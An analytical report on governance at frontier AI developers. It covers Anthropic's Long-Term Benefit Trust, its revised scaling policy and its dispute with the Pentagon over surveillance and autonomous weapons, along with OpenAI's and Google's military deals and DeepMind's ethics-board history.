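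None of the four remaining trustees made a career in AI safety research. Paul Christiano did, and he was one of the first five trustees, but he left in 2024 and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its members may be able to judge whether executives are being honest, but they will depend on experts to judge whether a model is dangerous, and most of those experts work for Anthropic or its rivals.

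The trust's directors are Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, whom loops identified by elimination as the trust's choice. The other directors are Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The trust's fourth seat has been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026.

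Narasimhan joined on April 14, which gave the trust's appointees four of the seven seats. Kreps left the following month. The trust's majority therefore lasted less than seven weeks, and Kreps's seat was still empty in late October. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by electing someone. Trustees who expected a serious dispute would probably have hurried to do so, though they may have been looking for the right person, and an empty seat does no harm while everybody agrees.

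### A dispute over a dangerous model

Suppose Anthropic finishes a powerful new model. The founders want to release it, while the trust's directors want to wait six months. Under the published rules, the dispute could go like this:

1. Management makes the initial decision, so the founders get their way unless the board steps in. The S-1 denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They can advise, and they can choose directors.
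2. If the board takes up the question and has all seven members, the trust's directors win by four votes to three. Management then has to wait, because the board can replace the chief executive.
3. If the trust's fourth seat is empty, the vote is three to three. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest. If that rule still applies, Dario Amodei can release the model.
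4. The trustees can try to fill the empty seat with someone who favours waiting. But one of their four seats is a "designated" seat with special rules. When the trustees fill it, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve their choice and let the employees decide by a vote.
5. If the designated director sides with the founders, they win by four votes to three. The trustees can remove that director, but unless they allege misconduct, the committee can again send the matter to the employees.

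*Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on TechCrunch, is the source for the rule about the designated seat. Under that rule, the trust can fill only three of the seven seats on its own. The charter before the listing gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, although a private agreement might have. Mowshowitz's remark that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust probably refers to the designated-seat rule.

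Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on the nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Nasdaq-listed companies normally need an independent nominating committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The exemption allows Amodei to help decide whether the trust's choice for that seat goes to a staff vote.

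The founders' power is also limited, because they can't dismiss the trust's directors. Only the Class T share carries that power. If a full board votes four to three for delay, the founders can try to persuade a director to switch sides, threaten to leave or appeal to the staff. OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in 2023, but they reversed their board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they also vote on the designated seat. Many own shares that would lose value if a rival got ahead, but many joined because of the mission, so it is hard to guess which side they would take.

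The weakest point is the first step, whether such questions must go to the board at all. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit mandate to leave them to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. OpenAI's rules are clearer than Anthropic's here because they give its safety committee written authority to stop a release.

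### How the trust could lose its power

In 2023, Anthropic described the trust as an experiment with a failsafe: a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic hadn't shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trust's power to do so depended on the size of the supermajority and who counted towards it, and Anthropic had published neither.

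By October 2026 the charter was public, and it allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. loops inferred that any way to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was private. A voting agreement that might restrict which directors the trust can choose was also private. Four days before the S-1, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. The S-1 and the final prospectus then explained how trustees take office and what each class of share can do. A summary is less useful than the agreement itself, because the outcome of a dispute depends on the exact wording.

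The Class F share would matter a great deal if the failsafe counts general votes. If the threshold were 75%, the founders, who start with 50.1%, would need another 24.9 points, or about half of all Class A votes. Outside shareholders couldn't reach even 50% without the founders, so the failsafe would protect the trust from investors acting alone but not from founders backed by half the Class A votes.

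Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer can't replace all the directors at once. Even if the Class T share passes to someone with no duty to the mission, the directors must still follow the public benefit provisions, though Anthropic created the trust because it didn't think that kind of legal duty was enough.

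The listing made it easier for shareholders to sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders of an unlisted benefit corporation need 2% of the stock to sue over how directors balance their duties, and 2% of Anthropic would cost nearly $30 billion. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. A charity concerned about AI safety could buy that many, but winning would still be hard.

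### Guardians who answer to nobody

A trust that shareholders can't easily control may be accountable to no one. A paper for the European Corporate Governance Institute, a research network, calls this danger "Ben and Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to leave the social mission to an independent board that chooses its own members. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and several American states sold their Unilever investments in response. Unilever couldn't simply overrule the board on the mission, but in 2022 it sold the Israeli business to a local licensee. The board then sued Unilever.

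Anthropic's trustees also choose their successors. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew themselves without limit. If they became lazy or took up causes largely unrelated to AI, neither the public nor ordinary shareholders could vote them out. Frazier calls choosing five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He adds that the founders helped pick the initial trustees, which may have helped the mission but makes the trustees' independence harder to judge.

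The trust's designers wanted to protect directors who put the public first. Ordinarily only shareholders elect a benefit corporation's directors, so such a director may lose the job, the designers explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic says it wanted directors to have "the requisite accountability and incentives" for decisions whose consequences reach far beyond the company. Because the trustees have no shares to protect, they can back a director who makes an expensive decision.

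This is a good reason to take some board seats away from shareholders, but it doesn't explain who will hold the trustees to account. OpenAI's foundation answers to two attorneys general. Anthropic and its large, long-standing stockholders can enforce its trust agreement in court, but they are the parties the trust is meant to restrain.

Anthropic's trustees have shown little sign of being overactive so far. They left a board seat empty for at least five months and have had no public dispute with management. The end of the Ben & Jerry's story may be more relevant, because Unilever used its control of the business to bypass the board. Anthropic's managers likewise control the models, the computers and most of the information that trustees would need in order to object.

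### What became of the commitment to pause

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally committed the company to pause training or delay release if its models became more capable before the required safeguards were ready, and to wait until those safeguards were ready. In a crisis, this commitment would have mattered more than most of these voting rules. The version of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required certain safeguards at each level. Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would make catastrophic misuse substantially easier than a search engine or textbook does, or that showed early signs of acting on their own.

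This was a real commitment because it specified a condition and, if that condition was met, a response that would hurt the company. But Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and its board, which the policy was supposed to bind, could amend it after consulting the trust.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the general descriptions in its safety policy with thresholds for particular abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or automating AI research. It also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without similar safeguards, since Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. In May 2025 it applied level 3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. About a week earlier it had narrowed the security standard for that level, so that it no longer required Anthropic to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The policy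 did make Anthropic add protections, but Anthropic also relaxed one requirement just before it would have had to comply.

The third version of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first category includes regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. Time magazine reported that Anthropic promises to delay development only if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

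Anthropic's main reason was that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that stopping wouldn't help anyone. The company also said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had not passed the rules it had hoped for, and that a single company might not be able to meet the strictest security requirements.

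These are serious reasons, but most were foreseeable in 2023. A promise to pause regardless of what rivals do is only useful if some rivals don't pause. The new conditions will also rarely be met at the same time, because a company with a dangerous model and competitors close behind can always doubt that it leads. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, warned in Time of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger can build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm because there are no fixed thresholds.

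The change doesn't prove that Anthropic was insincere in 2023. An honest company that had changed its mind would announce it in advance, as Anthropic did, instead of waiting to break the promise in a crisis. The change is much stronger evidence about whether Anthropic can keep to its mission under pressure, because the company withdrew its most demanding promise as the time to keep it approached. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too.

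There is some evidence on the other side. Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next generation of models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026). It had already given up its commitment to pause, so no rule forced the delay. How much the decision costs Anthropic depends on how long the delay lasts and whether the computers sit idle or do other profitable work.

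### The argument for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge comes from the usual defence of joining the race, that somebody will build very powerful AI anyway. The rest of the argument has three steps:

- Developers at the frontier have the most influence over how AI turns out. They can study the newest models, set an example for rivals, get a hearing from lawmakers and, if they are far enough ahead, slow down at the critical moment.
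- Anthropic would use this influence better than whoever took its place.
- These benefits outweigh the harm Anthropic does by making the race faster.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much depends on the last two steps. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if Anthropic builds the decisive system first and 20% if a rival does. If Anthropic has a 25% chance of being first, the overall risk is 17.5%. If it competes harder and raises that chance to 50%, the risk falls to 15%. But if the extra competition leaves everyone less time for precautions and adds three percentage points to the risk whichever company is first, the total is 18%, which is worse than if Anthropic had held back.

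The result also depends on how much more careful Anthropic is than its rivals. If a rival's figure is 14% instead of 20%, competing harder lowers the risk by one percentage point instead of 2.5, and even a small speed-up cancels the benefit. Nobody can measure these quantities well, and Anthropic's staff have to estimate them while working for one of the competitors.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) lists several points in Anthropic's favour before arguing against it: its models misbehave less than OpenAI's in ordinary ways, its commercial success helps it influence policy, and it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. CA23 believes Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then stop and use its lead for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. But CA23 expects that lead to be less than a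 month. If so, the plan has a serious problem, because even a successful race would allow only a few weeks of extra safety work.

Another objection concerns what Anthropic owes the public even if it can't stop the race. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because others would do it worse. But he thinks that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice. In September an interviewer asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Soares complains that Amodei turned to the recent resignation of an employee, Jacob Coxon, and said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". If a company justifies racing by the size of the danger, playing that danger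 down in public weakens its case for a coordinated slowdown.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic as a researcher in October 2024 and later led a team that built internal research infrastructure. He left in about August 2026. On November 26, a week after the listing, he published an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), saying he no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. He believes that the company's founding premise was sincere, that it selects altruistic people, and that Dario Amodei cares deeply about the world, and he doesn't accuse the company of hypocrisy.

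He argues that this sincerity makes the problem worse. The more strongly people believe that Anthropic will do good, the stronger the altruistic case for keeping it ahead, and the easier it becomes to justify compromises on safety. He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should do research that makes models more capable, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. He was disturbed by how much it took to justify any decision that might let Anthropic fall behind.

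According to Yang's summary of the letter, Zarkesh sees competitive pressure in two changes at Anthropic. The company weakened its commitment to pause, and it reversed a decision to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement under which a company keeps no record of what a customer sends to its models. Keeping records makes misuse easier to detect, but some business customers refuse to buy without the guarantee. The weakened pause commitment is the better example, because Anthropic gave competition as a reason for it, whereas customers can have good reasons to want privacy.

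Zarkesh also argues that Anthropic speeds up the race directly. Its advances push OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself, and Chinese developers can train models on Claude's answers (distillation). Zarkesh adds that Anthropic's hard line on China and on its rivals makes cooperation less likely. This part of the letter is more speculative, since OpenAI and Google would compete fiercely even without Anthropic, and nobody knows how much more slowly they would move.

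Zarkesh's account is most useful as evidence of how people inside Anthropic judge their rivals. When OpenAI published data on its pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model is learning during its initial training, people at Anthropic were inclined to see a competitive tactic rather than a sincere attempt at cooperation. Zarkesh thinks this was because, if OpenAI were serious about safety, Anthropic would have to reconsider whether its own racing did any good. He says he noticed how much this had shaped his own thinking only after he left, and that such a bias is hard to see when clever, well-meaning colleagues share it.

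The letter deserves some weight because leaving probably cost him a lot of money. If his shares vested over the usual four years, he lost more than half of his initial grant by leaving after about 22 months, three months before a record listing. That supports his sincerity but not his conclusions. He formed his present views during hundreds of conversations with staff at other developers, AI safety people and journalists, all of whom have their own biases. Anthropic's suspicion of OpenAI may also be partly justified, given OpenAI's record of changing its commitments.

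Defenders of Anthropic can accept much of the letter and still think the company should stay at the frontier. Zarkesh himself credits it with important alignment research, advancing the debate on regulation, and real investments in safety such as the postponed training. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, takes a similar middle position in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He thinks the company looks good if the problems of AI safety are hard but solvable with its methods. If they are much harder, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone, and being more careful than OpenAI won't be enough.

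## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, the month it dropped its commitment to pause, Anthropic kept a different promise at considerable risk. It refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The government responded by trying to cut the company off from federal agencies and defence contractors.

### From supplier to supply-chain risk

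Anthropic was an established military supplier before the dispute. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon added an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

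In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance violates fundamental rights.

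Surveillance was reportedly the harder issue. According to Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, which draws on the New York Times, the Pentagon wanted to analyse commercially available bulk data on Americans, such as location and web browsing records. Anthropic would have let the National Security Agency use Claude on material collected under the foreign surveillance law, but it wanted a binding promise about the commercial data.

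On February 24 Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use, and the second that it was essential to the military.

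Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

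### The rulings in California and Washington

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand.

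Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the undisputed evidence before Lin showed that the company can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's only remaining reason was its distrust of Anthropic, which was based largely on what the company had told the press.

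The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, upholding the designation by two votes to one under the second law, a 2018 act on procurement security. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be reason enough. The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so the two courts disagree about more than the wording of two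 statutes.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would rehear the case. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

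The government has a serious argument about its dependence on Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when a mission-critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. In March, Claude was the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. Commanders who depend on a single supplier have good reason to worry about its objections. That worry is a reason to change suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help with and Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but it doesn't justify forbidding a contractor to use Claude for unrelated work.

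### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter, which is about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic could lose much more from Hegseth's order, because it covered every company that sells to the military. Anthropic told the federal court for the Northern District of California that the full measures would eliminate 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was asking for an injunction, but the government offered no evidence against these figures.

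The known losses are modest. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government argued that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that it hadn't yet lost its federal contracts, although the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the Pentagon cancelled its own. Judge Lin answered that her injunction had prevented the damage.

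Anthropic still faced this risk when it went public. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) included the company's exposure to the president in the headline of their report on its S-1, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*.

The losses that Amodei expected on February 26 matter more for judging sincerity than the losses that followed. Hegseth had already threatened the designation, so Amodei knew roughly what he was risking. He couldn't know that a judge would block most of it within a month, though Anthropic said at once that Hegseth lacked the authority for his broadest order.

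### What it may have earned

The Decoder reported that after the refusal, the Claude app rose to first place in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. The downloads are evidence of goodwill, but most people who download a free app never pay for it.

The refusal's effect on recruitment is unknown but could be worth more than the contract. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for the most sought-after researchers has pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. If the refusal kept even one or two of them from leaving, Anthropic may have recovered the full value of the Pentagon agreement.

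The government also remained interested in Anthropic's products. In April, while the government was defending the designation in court, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports cited by Lin indicated that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying the model. Anthropic could not have counted on this in February, but it knew Claude would be hard to replace.

### The agreements OpenAI and Google signed

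OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon on February 27, the day of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", the condition Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI nevertheless claims three red lines: no use of its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. The weapons clause is weaker than the red line, since it applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

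The original surveillance clause was also vague. It banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and Transformer objected that almost any constraint would satisfy the clause. The Pentagon also might not consider purchased data private. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it buys smartphone location data and doesn't believe it needs a warrant.

On March 2 OpenAI and the Pentagon added to their agreement a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with commercially acquired data. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's models. As written, this comes close to the promise Anthropic had failed to get, although an agency could still say it had collected Americans' data unintentionally.

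OpenAI's limits may be easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. Its models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates its own safety filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearances follow the work. But Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert quoted by Transformer, points out that the published terms don't settle what happens if a filter blocks a lawful use. The arrangement weakens the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, because it gives OpenAI more continuing control over its models than Anthropic had.

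OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer, and that it opposed Anthropic's designation. In a leaked internal post, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he apologised for the tone and said the post didn't reflect his considered views.

Google confirmed its own classified deal on April 28, following OpenAI and xAI. The deal allows the Pentagon to use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web. Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) reports that it gives Google no veto. A spokesperson said that AI shouldn't be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but if Google has no veto, it gives up nothing by saying so, and the statement is weak evidence of its commitment.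 In February, however, Google had dropped out of a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, which is some evidence that it still turns down specific weapons work.

### Staff letters and court filings

In California, 38 employees of major AI companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warning that the government's measures would discourage experts from discussing how people might misuse AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed another in Washington. They were helping a competitor, but OpenAI's staff took only a modest risk because their employer had also opposed the designation.

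On April 27, 2026, more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google confirmed a deal for such work the next day. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with 2018, when a similar revolt led Google not to renew its part in Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. A petition by itself does an employer little harm, and by 2026 Google's rivals had already accepted the terms.

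Anthropic's staff pressed the company to hold out. Curi reports that researchers complicated its attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the clash, so Amodei may have had less freedom to give in than the heads of OpenAI and Google. That makes the refusal weaker evidence of his personal motives, but better evidence that Anthropic's staff can help hold it to a promise.

### Would a developer that cared only for profit have refused?

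A purely commercial company in Anthropic's position might well have refused too. Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer, so giving in would have damaged its standing with staff and customers more than it damaged OpenAI's. Keeping the bans also required little sacrifice. By Anthropic's account they had not affected a single government mission, and the company was willing to support nearly everything else the military does. After the designation, Amodei offered to keep supplying models at nominal cost during the transition and wrote that Anthropic had "much more in common" with the Pentagon than differences.

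The bans are also narrow. The surveillance ban protects only Americans, although Anthropic's mission is to benefit humanity. The ban on autonomous weapons is based on current models being unreliable, so Anthropic could drop it without changing its principles once models improve.

But a company that cared only about profit had an easier option. Since Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, it could have accepted "all lawful uses", announced that it still opposed surveillance and autonomous weapons, and kept the business. Three large competitors accepted that clause or a very similar one. Amodei instead risked billions of dollars and a long fight with a government that can also regulate his company. The Claude app's popularity came afterwards, and he had no guarantee that it would.

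Suppose that 70% of sincere developers in Anthropic's position would have refused, and 25% of purely commercial ones. An observer who started at even odds should then be 74% confident that Anthropic is sincere. If the benefits to its reputation were so obvious that half of the commercial developers would also have refused, the observer should be only 58% confident. These percentages are invented, but the first scenario seems closer to the truth, because the threat was explicit and the benefits were uncertain. The refusal is some of the better evidence for Anthropic's sincerity, though a reader who already distrusted the company could reasonably still distrust it.

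### Misuse by governments and dangerous models

The dispute was about how a customer may use an existing model. It shows that Anthropic will give up some sales to prevent certain kinds of misuse, even when the customer is its own government. It also shows how little one company's refusal can achieve, since OpenAI reached its deal with the Pentagon the day after Amodei refused. The refusal may still have had an indirect effect, because OpenAI strengthened its surveillance clause amid the public criticism that followed.

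Anthropic lost a customer by refusing Hegseth, but it could continue to train new models as fast as before. Building dangerous models carefully requires a different sacrifice, such as pausing training. A pause would let rivals overtake Anthropic, which its leaders consider bad for both the mission and the business.

In the same month, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause and refused the Pentagon's terms. It gave up the commitment largely because less careful developers would carry on if it paused. That argument applied equally to the Pentagon's terms, which OpenAI and xAI were ready to accept. One defence of the difference is that a company shouldn't take part in abuses merely because others will, whereas a pause is only worthwhile if it makes the world safer. But people who think that building such models is itself reckless would apply the first principle to the pause as well.

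## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as parts of larger companies

In February 2025, Google deleted its rule against building AI for weapons without needing approval from anyone outside the company. It accepted the Pentagon's terms in April 2026. OpenAI needs its foundation's written approval to change its mission, and Anthropic's trust can remove most of the directors it elects, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no comparable body. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns DeepMind outright. Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta, although he owns a much smaller share of the stock, and Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI.

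### The conditions of DeepMind's sale in 2014

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned over the Pentagon deal, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Google also promised never to use DeepMind's AI for military purposes.

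The founders may have given up money for these conditions. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, told The Guardian that to the best of his knowledge Google's offer wasn't the highest, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board. But Tallinn hadn't been party to the negotiations, and DeepMind also wanted access to Google's computing power, which may have been reason enough to accept a lower price. The choice is some evidence that the founders weren't interested only in money. It is much weaker evidence of Google's motives, because Google gave up almost nothing by agreeing to a board in 2014.

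Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* revealed in 2019 that the two companies had also signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. If DeepMind ever built AGI, the contract would put the core technology under the ethics board's control. One person familiar with the deal said this gave DeepMind solid legal backing, and another source said that all three founders sat on the board. A contract is normally stronger than a promise because the other side can sue, but subsidiaries rarely sue their parent companies, and Google was about to own DeepMind.

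For years DeepMind refused to say who was on the board or what it discussed. In January 2016 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that the board was still mostly educating its members and had done nothing major enough to announce. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence to The Guardian, saying that the board was meant for long-term problems, so doing the job well mattered more than doing it quickly. That was reasonable when AGI looked decades away, but the secrecy also meant that outsiders couldn't tell whether the board was preparing carefully or had stopped meeting.

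Outside overseers who know enough about AI to oversee a developer may also have the means and the motive to compete with it. *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind quoted in an online *Book review*, describes a safety board meeting held at SpaceX. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, attended and heard DeepMind's plans. Both then backed OpenAI, which angered Hassabis.

DeepMind was more open about a second panel, which reviewed its work with British hospitals. The members were unpaid, publicly named and free to say what they liked about the company. The panel ended after Google created its own health division in November 2018 and moved DeepMind's health team into it. The panel was well designed, but it depended on a company structure that Google could change.

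### The bid for independence and the merger with Google Brain

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. They suggested a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

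Google objected that it had put too much money into DeepMind to let it go. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, and most owners would refuse to give up a company after covering losses like that. The founders had the most bargaining power just before the sale, when they could still have refused to sell. Once Google held all the shares, they needed its agreement for any new structure.

The outcome also casts doubt on the 2014 contract. If the founders had a legal right to keep AGI out of Google's control, they had less reason to spend years asking for a new structure, and Google would have had to bargain with them to remove that right. Neither company has published the contract. It may have been weaker than Hodson's source believed, or the founders may have wanted protection for everything DeepMind made before AGI.

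Hassabis had another source of power. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to him and his research programme than to Google, and Google didn't want them to leave for Facebook or Apple, so he could have threatened to go and take many of them with him. He stayed, as we would expect if he had accepted Google's aims, or if he thought he could do more good inside the company.

In April 2023, five months after the launch of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined laboratory, with Jeff Dean as its chief scientist. Hassabis now ran much more of Google's AI research, but the laboratory was also responsible for Gemini, the model that Google's products would depend on.

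### Google's pledge on weapons

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after the staff revolt over Project Maven, and included a list of applications it would not pursue. SiliconANGLE (2025) described this list as ruling out tools that could be used for weapons or surveillance, but the original wording was narrower, and Google could still sell logistics software to the army. According to Turner, who quotes it, the list covered weapons meant mainly to injure people or to help directly in injuring them, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

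The pledge had some effect even though nobody outside Google could enforce it. Later in 2018 Google dropped its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, so it probably gave up only a modest chance of winning. DeepMind and its co-founders made a stronger commitment that year when they signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

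Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. In the new principles, it promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" and refers to international law and human rights. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, announced the update in Google's *Responsible AI*. The Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) reports that they cited global competition for AI leadership in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape" and said that democracies should lead.

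This argument is serious, because the war in Ukraine had changed many people's minds about military technology since 2018, and an honest company may revise a rule it no longer believes in. But Hassabis later told an interviewer that the principles hadn't changed, because the fundamental one had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner objects that a real principle binds a company in advance, so that it can't argue its way around the rule when a tempting case comes up. He is right that a binding rule differs from a weighing of benefits and harms. Under the 2018 wording, a Google employee could say that the company had ruled out a proposed targeting system. Under the new wording, the employee has to persuade managers that the harms are too large, and those managers may also be responsible for winning the contract.

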